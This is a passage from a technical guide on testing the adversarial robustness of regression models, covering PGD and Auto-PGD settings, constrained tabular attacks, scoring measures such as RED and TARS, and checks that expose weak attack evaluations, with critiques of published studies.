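If an attack with the longest step returned its last point, the model's output there would be far below the clean prediction. More steps would fix the search with the shortest step, but they would not improve the one in the second row, because it keeps jumping over the peak.

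### Letting the attack set its own step size

Auto-PGD, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, adjusts the step size according to the progress of the run. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use a rule of this kind for classifiers of tabular data. The step size starts at 2ε. At a series of checkpoints, the attack halves it if either of these conditions holds:

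- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective.
- The attack kept the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best value has not improved since.

Long early steps explore the permitted region, and shorter later steps refine the result. When Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also returns to the best point found so far. Each update uses momentum, combining 75% of the newly computed move with 25% of the previous one to dampen zigzagging. In the example above, the halving rule without momentum reaches 10.45 after five halvings, and the tester does not have to choose a step size.

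The rule carries over to regression almost unchanged. It depends only on whether the objective rose, so it works the same way whether a price is in euros or thousands of euros. The classifier losses, however, have to be replaced. Auto-PGD's alternative to cross-entropy, for example, is a ratio of differences between class scores, which a model with a single output doesn't have. The tester can instead maximize f in one run and −f in another. Squared error would also work mechanically, but it brings back the direction problem. A run that climbs steadily in the less damaging direction meets neither condition for halving the step, so the rule doesn't detect the problem.

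Regression attacks also need a different stopping rule. An attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the model mislabels an input, and later restarts can skip that input. In regression, further search may always find a larger error, so every input needs the full number of steps from every starting point.

### How many steps and restarts are enough

For the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps with a step size of 1, presumably one of the 255 pixel levels. If so, 100 steps add up to 12.5 times the budget. They add that the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size, and that some models have required a million steps. They also see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not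 1,000.

They test any chosen number of steps by doubling it, which should not make the attack more successful. For a regression model, the test needs a margin, because the error is continuous and a longer run will often raise it slightly. The tester might decide in advance that doubling must not raise the error found by more than 1% on any input. Plotting the best output against the number of steps for a few inputs shows whether the curve has levelled off.

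When the objective levels off over the steps, the search has stopped climbing but may not have reached the highest peak. Haldar and Song show that, for a smooth objective, the input space divides into regions, and every path that starts in the same region ends at the same peak or saddle point. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but higher points exist nearby. A restart may therefore take the search to another peak, which more steps from the same starting point won't do.

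Carlini and colleagues report that using at least 10 random starting points has proved effective. Whether 10 are enough depends on how many of the possible starts lead to the largest error. If 20% do, ten independent starts miss it about 11% of the time. If only 1% do, ten starts miss it about 90% of the time, and the tester needs about 300 for a 95% chance of finding it. If one start out of ten reaches an error far above the rest, ten may be too few, because an eleventh could well reach a larger one.

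With 100 steps, 10 starts and both directions, the attack computes 2,000 gradients per input. This takes a lot of compute for a large image network but little for the small networks common in tabular regression.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The history of one defence for image classifiers shows what a short attack can miss. In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network on clean and attacked images and penalises differences between the class scores it gives to the two versions of each image. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a white-box PGD attack that aimed for chosen wrong labels, compared with 1.5% for earlier work.

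Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD for many more steps in the same threat model and reduced the accuracy to 0.6%. Mosbach and colleagues tested this defence and two variants that need less computation on smaller images, using long attacks with many restarts. They found that these variants made the search harder without making the networks more robust. Adversarial logit pairing seemed to help in some settings, but much less than originally claimed. Carlini and colleagues list both re-evaluations among the many that exposed faulty or incomplete tests of defences.

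The same idea applies to regression. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* writes the pairing penalty as the squared difference between f(x) and f(x′), where x′ is the attacked input. This formula doesn't require classes, so a regression model trained with such a penalty may look robust under a short attack for the same reason.

Since 2020, AutoAttack has been a common first test of the robustness of image classifiers. It is a fixed package of two Auto-PGD attacks, another gradient-based attack and a black-box search. Its losses and stopping rules assume class labels, so a regression tester can reuse the Auto-PGD search but not the unmodified package. Even for classifiers, a standard package doesn't replace an adaptive attack.

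### What regression studies have run

Three studies that attack regression models with PGD fall short of these recommendations in different ways.

| | Nguyen and Raff | Yu and colleagues | *A unified Bayesian framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | ℓ∞, 0.1 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 2 |
| Steps | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Step size | 0.025 | 0.1 | left to the code repository |
| Random start | no | not in the main text | optional in the description of PGD |
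| Restarts | none | none reported | none reported |
| Convergence check | none, but FGSM at the same budget | none, and FGSM at a smaller budget | none, but one-step attack at the same budget |

Nguyen and Raff used five public datasets. The targets are Boston house values, murders in US communities, the position of CT scan slices along the body, malware risk scores, and, in the one dataset with two targets, wear in the compressor and turbine of a simulated ship engine. The datasets range from 506 rows with 13 features to 107,856 rows with 482 features. Each network had one hidden layer as wide as its input, and they trained it six times from different random initialisations.

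They compared undefended networks with three defences. Their own defence, ANSR, penalises output changes under random perturbations, but only when a change exceeds the difference between the true values of a training point and its nearest neighbour. Pseudo-Huber training uses a loss that gives less weight to outliers, and gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients. The table gives mean squared errors on the test sets.

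| Target | Undefended, clean | Undefended, FGSM | Undefended, PGD | ANSR, PGD | Pseudo-Huber, PGD | Gradient regularisation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House values | 14.7 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 25.0 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| Murders | 1,840 | 2,010 | 2,010 | 287 | 354 | 1,910 |
| CT slices | 94.1 | 516 | 522 | 321 | 545 | 376 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.287 | 0.157 |
| Compressor wear | 0.0003 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 | 0.0118 | 0.0144 | 0.0142 |
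| Turbine wear | 0.0001 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 | 0.0127 | 0.0154 | 0.0133 |

The attacks raise the root mean squared error for house values from about $3,800 to $7,000 and the mean squared error for turbine wear roughly 95-fold. ANSR has the lowest error under PGD on five of the six targets, but its advantage varies widely. On turbine wear, the advantage is much smaller than the variation between retrained networks. On the murder data, most of the gain is present even without an attack, because ANSR cuts the clean error from 1,840 to 252. On CT slices, ANSR raises the clean error from 94 to 145, and a network combining all three defences has a lower error than ANSR under PGD, at 270.

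The comparison between FGSM and PGD is less reassuring, because on five of the six targets, ten steps of PGD raise the undefended network's error by only about 1% or less over the single step of FGSM. The networks may be nearly linear within the budget, in which case one step is almost optimal. But both attacks also follow the sign of the initial residual, so they could both be missing the same larger errors. Random starts and a run in each direction would help to distinguish these explanations. On the malware data with gradient regularisation, PGD produces a smaller error than FGSM (0.157 against 0.169). The gap is small compared with the variation between networks, but Carlini and colleagues treat any such reversal as a sign that the iterative attack may be faulty. Keeping the more damaging of the two perturbations for each input would have prevented this reversal.

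The settings limit how far the search can move. Four steps of 0.025 take a feature to the edge of the budget, and the remaining six can bring it back only to −0.05. The paper's formula for PGD also takes the gradient at the clean input at every step, which, followed literally, would produce the same perturbation as FGSM. The results of the two attacks differ, so the code presumably recomputed the gradient at each step, as PGD should.

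Nguyen and Raff also tuned the defences to reduce error under the same PGD attack they then used to compare them. On the malware data, this led to a gradient penalty 29 times as strong as the usual choice. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to build it. ANSR also resembles logit pairing, since both penalise differences between the outputs at a clean input and a nearby one. These experiments can't rule out that ANSR's advantage would shrink under longer attacks with restarts.

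Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, train networks to discard information in the input that doesn't help the prediction. They attack these networks and five other kinds of network on four tabular datasets and two image datasets. They give FGSM a budget of 0.1 on the tabular data and 1/255 on the images, and PGD a budget of 0.3. Because PGD has both more steps and a larger budget, comparing the two attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps.

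On California house prices, the root mean squared error of their network is about 0.25 on clean data, 0.635 under FGSM and 0.755 under PGD, which had three times the budget. If the network were linear, tripling the budget would raise the error to about 1.4. Either the output flattens out as the perturbation grows, or five PGD steps missed much of the error increase possible within the budget. Running FGSM at 0.3 would have needed only one gradient per input and might have shown which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to the image results. When the task is estimating people's ages from photographs, the error rises only from 10.8 to 12.1 although the stated budget is about 76 times as large. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the competing methods under both attacks, but on the house prices one competing method has a lower error under PGD, at 0.732.

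The 50-step attack in *A unified Bayesian framework* looks much stronger on paper. The study uses Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many plausible settings of their parameters. It compares a one-step attack, 50 steps of PGD, and an attack called PGD+ that spends 25 steps on the prediction error and 25 on increasing the model's uncertainty. The root mean squared errors of the undefended networks are:

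| Dataset | Clean | One step | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.75 | 15.32 | 15.19 | 22.47 |
| Energy | 2.32 | 8.14 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| California housing | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.76 |

On two of the three datasets, PGD with 50 steps does slightly less damage than a single step. PGD+ uses the same total number of steps and the same stated budget, yet it raises the error on Wine by another 48%. Unless PGD+ exceeded the budget, ordinary PGD stopped far short of the worst case.

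The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison between models. On California housing, the undefended network has a lower error under PGD than a network trained on a mixture of attacks (0.43 against 0.52), but a higher error under PGD+ (0.76 against 0.63). Running PGD with several restarts and plotting error against step number would show whether it needed a better starting point, a different step size or another objective.

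*An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* uses the Jacobian to derive a white-box attack on tabular models. The attack does more damage than random perturbations on public and industrial data. But random noise is a weak baseline, especially when there are many features, so a comparison with PGD from several starting points would be a better test of the attack's strength.

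### Scaled, whole-number and linked features

In tabular data, a perturbation can satisfy the norm budget and still produce an impossible record. Normalising the features puts them on a common scale but doesn't make every small change realistic. Suppose the number of rooms in a house has a standard deviation of 0.7. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations then lets the attack add 0.07 of a room. If the attack must keep whole numbers, the feature can't change within that budget, and adding one room would take a budget of about 1.4 standard deviations.

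Nguyen and Raff let the attack change every feature freely. The features in their malware data record what programs did when they ran, and about 89% of the entries are zero. Shifting nearly all of these entries by 0.1 may create an input that no program could produce. The resulting error is a valid lower bound for the stated budget, but a real attacker might not be able to cause it.

Rounding the final perturbation changes the model's output and can undo the attack's effect, so the tester must at least run the model again on the rounded input. When only a few features are restricted to whole numbers, an exhaustive search over their values is better. Five features with three permitted values each give 243 combinations, and PGD can search over the continuous features for each combination.

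Simonetto and colleagues describe four kinds of constraint: features that the attacker can't change, upper and lower limits, feature types (continuous, whole-number or categorical), and relations between features. In their credit-scoring data, for example, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and a client's open accounts can't outnumber the total accounts. Their attack, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), subtracts a penalty from the objective for each violated relation:

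min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

A 48-month loan to a client with nine open accounts but only seven accounts in total has a penalty of 14, made up of 12 for the loan term and 2 for the accounts. After each step, a repair operation restores exact equalities, feature types and limits. The attack runs once from the clean input and once from a random point, and each run succeeds on some inputs where the other fails.

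CAPGD was tested on five kinds of classifier and four datasets, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An older constrained version of PGD started at the clean input and cut its step size on a fixed schedule. On the credit data, the older attack left one model's accuracy unchanged at 68.3%, while CAPGD cut it to 0.2%. The new step-size rule was only one of several changes, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to it. On a fourth dataset, of network traffic with 360 linear constraints, no gradient attack had any effect and accuracy stayed above 95%. Adding a gradient-free evolutionary search to CAPGD lowered accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points compared with CAPGD alone. That largest drop must have been on the network-traffic data, because only those models were still accurate enough after CAPGD to fall that far.

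Adapting CAPGD to regression requires care with the output's units. Cross-entropy is usually modest in size, but a regression output may be a price in euros, whose gradient can be thousands of times larger than that of the penalties. The search would then increase the predicted price regardless of the constraints. If the same price is in millions of euros, the penalties dominate and the search barely changes the prediction. Dividing the output by its standard deviation in the training data gives a reasonable starting balance, and the tester can then try several penalty weights. Only perturbations that satisfy every constraint should count towards the reported error.

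Some relations between columns need no penalty. If one column is the sum of two others, the attack can change the two parts and recompute the total before each run of the model. The gradient then includes the effect of the total, and every point the search visits satisfies the relation.

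## Scoring an attack when there is no wrong class

After the search, the tester has one damaging perturbation for each test input and needs to turn the resulting outputs into a score. For classifiers, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the percentage of initially correct inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack, and adversarial accuracy as the percentage of all inputs that it still classifies correctly. Both depend on whether the predicted label is correct, and a regression model doesn't predict labels. Yu and colleagues note that regression also lacks a formal definition of an adversarial attack.

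### Four measures

Let eᵢ = |f(xᵢ + δᵢ) − yᵢ| be the largest error the attack found on input i, and let mᵢ = |f(xᵢ + δᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| be the largest change it found from the clean prediction. Four measures replace accuracy under attack.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error under attack | average of eᵢ | How wrong do the predictions become? |
| Mean change from the clean prediction | average of mᵢ | How far can an attacker move the predictions? |
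| Share beyond the tolerance | share of inputs with mᵢ ≥ τ (or eᵢ ≥ τ) | How often is the damage large enough to matter? |
| Smallest damaging perturbation | smallest size of δ that gives mᵢ ≥ τ (or eᵢ ≥ τ) | How much must an attacker change the input? |

Mean error is the usual choice in theoretical work. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) uses the squared version, which reduces to the ordinary squared error when the attack budget is zero. It measures error from the true function, but a tester normally has only recorded outcomes, which include noise that no model could predict.

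Mean error under attack combines ordinary inaccuracy with sensitivity to the attack. The change from the clean prediction, mᵢ, isolates the sensitivity, but a model that always returns the same number gets a perfect score on it. A tester should therefore report both. They are linked because the error under attack, eᵢ, can't exceed the clean error plus mᵢ.

The share of predictions with errors beyond the tolerance τ is the closest equivalent to an attack's success rate against a classifier. If the tester measures error from the true outcome, some errors may exceed τ before any attack. Suppose this is true for 10 of 100 inputs, and the attack pushes the error past τ for 36 of the other 90. Then 46% of the predictions are unacceptable under attack, but the attack's own success rate is 36/90, or 40%. The tester has to say which figure they are reporting.

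The tolerance should be based on how the model is used. For a model that predicts drug doses, it could be the smallest error that would harm a patient. The tolerance should also be larger than any change in the true value that the perturbation could cause.

### How minimum-perturbation attacks work

Unlike PGD, a minimum-perturbation attack fixes how far the output must move and searches for the smallest input change that moves it that far. For a linear model, the smallest perturbation that moves the output by τ has size exactly τ/‖β‖_q. With the coefficients (2, −1, 0.5) from the earlier example and τ = 0.5, this size is 0.5/3.5 = 0.143 under ℓ∞ and 0.5/2.29 = 0.218 under ℓ2.

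For other models, one method puts both aims into a single formula. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) adapts a well-known attack on classifiers and minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · max(f(x) + t − f(x + δ), 0).

The first term is the size of the perturbation, and the second is c times the amount by which the output still falls short of the required rise t. In a linear model whose gradient has length 2, moving one unit along the gradient adds 1 to the first term and removes 2c from the second, so the attack stays at the clean input unless c is above 0.5. The right value of c differs between inputs, so the attack tries nine values by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. It keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeded.

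The study compared this attack with an iterated FGSM attack that it ran at 30 different budgets. It required the output to rise by 0.2. These are the results for a small neural network that estimates drivers' drowsiness from brain signals, trained and tested on the same people:

| | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 size of the perturbation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0 | 0.136 |
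| Minimum-perturbation attack | 99.94% | 0.59 | 0.237 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.54% | 1.73 | 0.279 |
| Random noise | 0% | 1.87 | 0.136 |

The two attacks have nearly the same success rate, but the minimum-perturbation attack needs a perturbation only a third as large. Its error is lower because it stops once the output has risen by 0.2, not because it is weaker. Adding 0.2 to every prediction would raise the error to about 0.24 if the clean errors averaged zero. The error under such an attack therefore reflects the tester's choice of t and is a poor measure of the worst case.

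Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *HO-FMN*, build on a faster method, the fast minimum-norm attack, which adjusts the budget during the run:

1. Start at the clean input with no limit on the size of the perturbation.
2. Take a gradient step towards success.
3. If the perturbation now succeeds, tighten the limit by a small percentage. If it fails, loosen the limit by the same percentage.
4. Project the perturbation back inside the limit and repeat. The percentage starts at 5% and shrinks over the run, so the limit settles down.
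5. Return the smallest perturbation that succeeded.

Mura and colleagues attack classifiers, where success means a wrong label. For regression, the tester can run the attack twice, first requiring f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + τ and then f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) − τ, and keep the smaller perturbation.

A weak search makes the model look more robust here too, but it gives an upper bound instead of a lower bound. The smallest damaging perturbation can be no larger than the one found, and a better search might find a smaller one. A certified radius, explained later, gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest damaging perturbation.

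### One run, a whole curve

Suppose a minimum-perturbation attack on five inputs finds that the smallest damaging perturbations have sizes 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.30. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 succeeds on the first two, so the success rate is 40%. The rate rises to 60% at a budget of 0.10, 80% at 0.15 and 100% at 0.30. One run gives the success rate at every budget, because the rate at budget ε is the share of inputs whose smallest damaging perturbation is no larger than ε.

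Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median size as a single summary. In the example the median is 0.06 and the mean is 0.11, because one resistant input pulls the mean up. Mura and colleagues use the median because outliers affect it less and because it is the budget at which half of the inputs fail. Unlike the mean, the median is also still defined if the attack never succeeds on a few inputs.

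This curve holds for one tolerance τ, and a new τ requires a new run. A fixed-budget attack saves the largest error it finds on each input, so one run gives the share of inputs whose error exceeds any given τ, but only at one budget. It suits a tester who knows the realistic budget but not the tolerance, while the attack that produced this curve suits one who knows only the tolerance.

A third curve plots mean error under attack against the budget and needs no tolerance. Each budget requires a separate attack, but starting each search from the best perturbation at the previous budget saves computation, and keeping that perturbation as a candidate ensures that the curve never falls. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of control systems that learn a model of their surroundings, summarizes a curve of performance against budget by the area under it, adjusted for clean performance. Such an area helps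 rank many models, but it depends on the largest budget included and can be the same for a model that fails suddenly as for one that declines slowly.

### Relative Error Deviation

Comparing models across datasets is difficult when one predicts births and another solar power. Zhang and colleagues propose Relative Error Deviation (RED), which divides the change in error by the clean error:

RED = (error under attack − clean error) / clean error.

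A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For a targeted attack, the errors are distances from the attacker's target and the numerator changes sign, so a higher RED always means a more effective attack. The scales still differ, because a targeted attack can score at most 1, when it hits its target exactly, while an untargeted attack's score has no upper limit.

Suppose an attack raises one model's error from 0.02 to 0.10 and another's from 0.40 to 0.80:

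| | Clean error | Error under attack | Increase | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 |

RED makes model A look four times as vulnerable as model B, although B's error rises five times as much and ends eight times as high. A is therefore the better choice if both models are meant for the same task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RED can overstate the damage when the clean error is very low, and they plot absolute error against the budget alongside it. They also suggest that long-term forecasts may seem more robust than short-term ones partly because their clean errors are larger.

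The choice of reference value matters even more. The paper's pseudocode computes RED using the model's own clean prediction as the reference, the same one the attack maximises distance from. This makes the clean error exactly zero, so the score is the error under attack divided by the tiny constant. The published scores were almost certainly computed from true outcomes instead. One of them, for untargeted attacks, is −0.01, which is impossible with the pseudocode's reference because distances cannot be negative. The paper's description of its accuracy measures also compares predictions with the true values. Anyone who reuses the pseudocode would therefore need to change the line that sets the reference.

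The order of averaging and dividing can also change the result. If two inputs have clean errors of 0.001 and 1, and an attack adds 0.1 to each error, their RED scores are 100 and 0.1, which average about 50. Averaging the errors first and then dividing gives 0.2.

### The wind-power study

Heinrich and colleagues (2023) faced a related problem with attacks that aim for a particular forecast. Such an attack may miss its target and still ruin the forecast, or hit its target with little loss of accuracy, so they score the loss of accuracy and the closeness to the target separately.

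The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) is exp(1 − A/C), where C is the clean forecast's root mean squared error and A is the error under attack. The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) is exp(1 − D/T), where D is the clean forecast's distance from the attacker's target and T is the attacked forecast's distance from it. Both scores have a maximum of 1, meaning the attack did no harm of that kind. An attack that doubles the error lowers the PRS to 0.37, as does halving the distance to the target for the DRS. When the attacker only wants the forecast to lie within a band, D and T measure how far each forecast lies outside it. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is the harmonic mean, 2 · PRS · DRS/(PRS + DRS), which is low if either score is low. A weight can make one score count for more.

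A/C − 1 is the untargeted RED, so PRS equals exp(−RED) whenever the attack raises the error. PRS therefore has the same weakness as RED. In the example above, model A would score 0.02 and model B 0.37.

The study tested two kinds of forecasting model. A recurrent network predicts a single wind farm's output for the next eight hours from its output over the past 12 hours and a wind-speed forecast. The researchers trained one for each of ten Australian farms. A convolutional network predicts wind power for all of Germany, using five hourly weather maps of 100 by 85 cells for each hour of output. The researchers trained eight of these on different periods.

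Heinrich and colleagues let the attacks change only the wind speeds, each by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. According to the power curve of a common turbine, such a change should never alter the true output by more than 10% of capacity. They ran PGD for 100 steps because doubling that number didn't make the attack more successful. As a baseline, they drew random noise 100 times for each input and kept the most damaging draw. The targeted attacks were meant to produce rising, falling, constant or zigzag forecasts, and the semi-targeted ones to move forecasts into one of the four quarters of the range from zero to full capacity. They also trained a second version of each model entirely on inputs attacked with untargeted PGD.

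Errors in the table are percentages of installed capacity, and the ranges cover the four bands or targets.

| | Farm | Farm, adversarially trained | Germany | Germany, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 12.90 | 13.24 | 5.24 | 6.22 |
| Error under noise | 13.01 | 13.29 | 5.22 | 6.21 |
| Error under untargeted PGD | 15.30 | 14.99 | 46.18 | 7.77 |
| PRS under untargeted PGD | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
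| TARS, semi-targeted | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 |
| TARS, targeted | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 |

The ordinary Germany model's error rises by 41 percentage points, far more than the 10 points by which the true output could have moved. The farm model's error rises by only 2.4 points, which a correct response to the altered wind could explain. On one example forecast, a targeted attack needed 20 times the budget to get close to its target, and the altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the forecast. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that the farm model was behaving as physics requires.

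They attribute the difference between the models to the number of inputs. An attacker can change 42,500 wind speeds in the maps for each hour of output, while the farm forecast uses only eight in total. This is plausible, but the models also differ in architecture, training data and task, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference is responsible.

The scores need care in three places:

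- The adversarially trained Germany model and the ordinary farm model have nearly the same PRS, 0.82 and 0.79, although the farm model's error under attack is twice as large.
- Noise slightly lowers the Germany model's average error, yet its PRS is 0.93 and not 1. The researchers score each forecast separately, and the ceiling prevents forecasts that improve from offsetting those that get worse.
- If a clean forecast already lies in the attacker's band, D is zero and the DRS is automatically 1. This may be why the ordinary Germany model has a DRS of 0.59 for one band and at most 0.18 for the other three.

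*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) adopts all three scores for a classifier, with average precision in place of forecast error. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) uses the wind-power attack as a baseline for attacks on weather forecasts in chosen places. It separately reports the distance from the target inside the chosen area, unwanted changes outside it, the total change to the input, and how far the attack disturbs the input's normal correlations across space and time. In its example, a false forecast of heavy rain in Iowa, the wind-power attack produces the false forecast but leaves visible changes elsewhere on the input map, which a single score for forecast damage would miss.

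### Rare failures and the worst result per input

Suppose an attack on one model produces an error of 1 on each of 100 inputs. On a second model, it produces errors of 0.5 on 99 inputs and 50.5 on the last. Both models have a mean error of 1, but the second could be far more dangerous.

| | Mean | Root mean squared error | Mean of the worst 10% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
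| Second model | 1.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

In the wind-power study, after adversarial training, at least three quarters of the Germany forecasts had a TARS above 0.55 under every targeted attack, but the attacks still succeeded on individual forecasts.

*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) reports a mean, a worst case and a worst-10% figure. It takes the worst 10% over many perturbations of each test input, so the figure describes the error that the most damaging perturbations cause at a typical input. Finding the inputs that fail worst requires ranking the inputs by their largest error. Nguyen and Raff looked for a pattern in such failures by plotting each input's error under PGD against its distance from its nearest neighbour. They found no particular relationship, so unusual inputs did not clearly have larger errors.

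When a tester runs several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend keeping the worst result for each input. Suppose one attack finds errors of 5 and 1 on two inputs, and another finds 1 and 5. Each attack has a mean error of 3, but keeping the worst error for each input gives a mean of 5. The same rule applies to restarts, upward and downward runs, random noise and the clean input. For a minimum-perturbation attack, the tester keeps the smallest successful perturbation instead.

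This also avoids claiming that one model is more robust to attack X and another to attack Y. Carlini and colleagues consider such claims useless, especially if one of the attacks is weak. They add that the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result. That may be less true in regression when the attacks push the output in opposite directions.

### Units that a user can judge

A budget of 0.15 standard deviations means little to a grid operator, but the operator can compare half a metre per second with the normal error of a wind forecast. Likewise, if the error is given as 46% of installed capacity, the operator can see how much power might be missing.

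Scaling ε can also change a test by accident. Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input series, which is in squared units. If a series in megawatts has a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100, so ε = 0.5 allows changes of 50 megawatts. In gigawatts, the same series has a variance of 0.0001, and the same ε allows changes of 0.05 megawatts. Unless the data are standardised first, this change of unit makes the allowed changes a thousand times smaller. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation avoids this problem because the standard deviation is in the same units as the series.

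Even a sensible norm doesn't show whether a change is large for a particular dataset. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) therefore compares the size of the perturbation with the distance from the input to its closest neighbour in the data. If an attack changes a house's record by more than the distance to the closest real record, the altered record arguably describes a different house.

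### What a report must state

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to report clean performance and every attack setting, including how they chose it, and to release the code and the trained model. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates. For a regression model, a reader needs the following to interpret the result:

- the threat model, with the norm, the budget in the units of each feature, and any constraints on the record
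- the reference value, and the tolerance with the reason for choosing it
- the largest plausible change in the true value within the budget
- the clean error on the same test inputs, in the same units as the error under attack
- the objective, the directions tried, and the number of steps, step size and starting points
- the mean, the median, the mean of the worst 10% and the largest of the per-input worst errors, with the number of inputs tested
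- a curve of error or success rate against the budget
- the formula for any relative score, including its reference value and whether the tester averaged before or after dividing

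## Checks that expose a weak attack

Comparing two attacks helps a tester tell a robust model from a poor search when one attack should do better on any model. If that attack does worse, something is wrong with the search. Carlini and colleagues collect such comparisons in a checklist for testing defended classifiers. They included each item because it would have exposed several faulty evaluations they knew of. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could pass them all and some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

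### Comparisons with a known winner

**An iterative attack should find at least as large an error as FGSM**, because it can take the same step and then keep searching. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives an extreme example. An image classifier trained on FGSM attacks was more accurate on images attacked with FGSM (88.5%) than on clean images (71%), but PGD with 25 steps cut its accuracy to zero. If many steps do worse than one, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the objective against the step number for a single input. The objective should improve on most steps, and a smaller step size may help if it doesn't. On a regression model, the tester should compare the two attacks separately for runs that raise the output and runs that lower it.

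**A larger budget should do more damage.** Every perturbation within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so the worst-case error can't fall as ε grows. In regression it can stay level, for example when a forecast has already reached its floor of zero. If the error an attack finds falls as ε grows, the attack has missed a worse perturbation. A flat curve may also mean the attack is weak, but doesn't prove it.

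Gomes objects that most of these checks give only a yes or a no, but the size of the change is also informative. When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell by 26 to 34 percentage points on nine published defences, but by only 6 points on Feature Scatter and 3.5 on Adversarial Interpolation. Both later proved much less robust under a stronger attack than they had appeared under PGD.

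**White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks.** An attacker who knows the gradients can ignore them and query the model, so extra knowledge can't make the best attack weaker. If a query-only attack finds larger errors, the model's gradients are probably a poor guide for the search. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two attacks on each input, because an average can hide the inputs on which the gradient attack fails. The tester can then look for something those inputs have in common.

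One query-only attack they recommend is SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates the gradient from pairs of outputs. It draws a list v of random +1s and −1s, one for each feature, and runs the model at x + cv and x − cv for a small distance c. The estimate is

(f(x + cv) − f(x − cv)) / (2c) · v,

averaged over many draws of v. Because it measures real changes in the output, it can work where the gradient from the software is zero or wrong. It suits regression well, since the output is already a number. It has several settings that are hard to tune, though, and black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. If SPSA loses after a few hundred queries, the result says little about the model.

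**Gradient attacks should beat random noise.** Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input. Random noise falls further short of the worst case as the number of features grows. On a linear model with ten equal coefficients, the best of 10,000 uniform draws shifts the prediction by about two thirds of the maximum possible amount. With 10,000 features, it achieves about 2%. Even a poor attack can therefore beat noise on a high-dimensional input, so doing so is only weak evidence that the attack is good, but losing to noise is strong evidence that it is bad.

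**The search should have converged.** Doubling the number of steps tests this, but an attack can stop improving without having found the worst case. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attacked handwritten-digit classifiers that had been trained with added noise to protect the privacy of the training data. With certain privacy settings, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100% after about ten steps on one network but reached 100% on another. Boenisch and colleagues attribute the plateau to gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the gradients fail to guide the attack to them.

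### A huge budget when there is no chance level

An attacker who may change every pixel by up to half its range can turn any image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should succeed on every input. Carlini and colleagues treat any failure in this unlimited case as a sign that the tester is applying the attack incorrectly.

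Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found such failures in undefended classifiers that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They trained each type of model once on clear marks only and once on a set that included borderline marks. They then ran Auto-PGD on 1,000 clear bubbles that the model had classified correctly. A budget of 255/255 lets every pixel take any value. The table gives accuracy under attack.

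| Model and training data | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |

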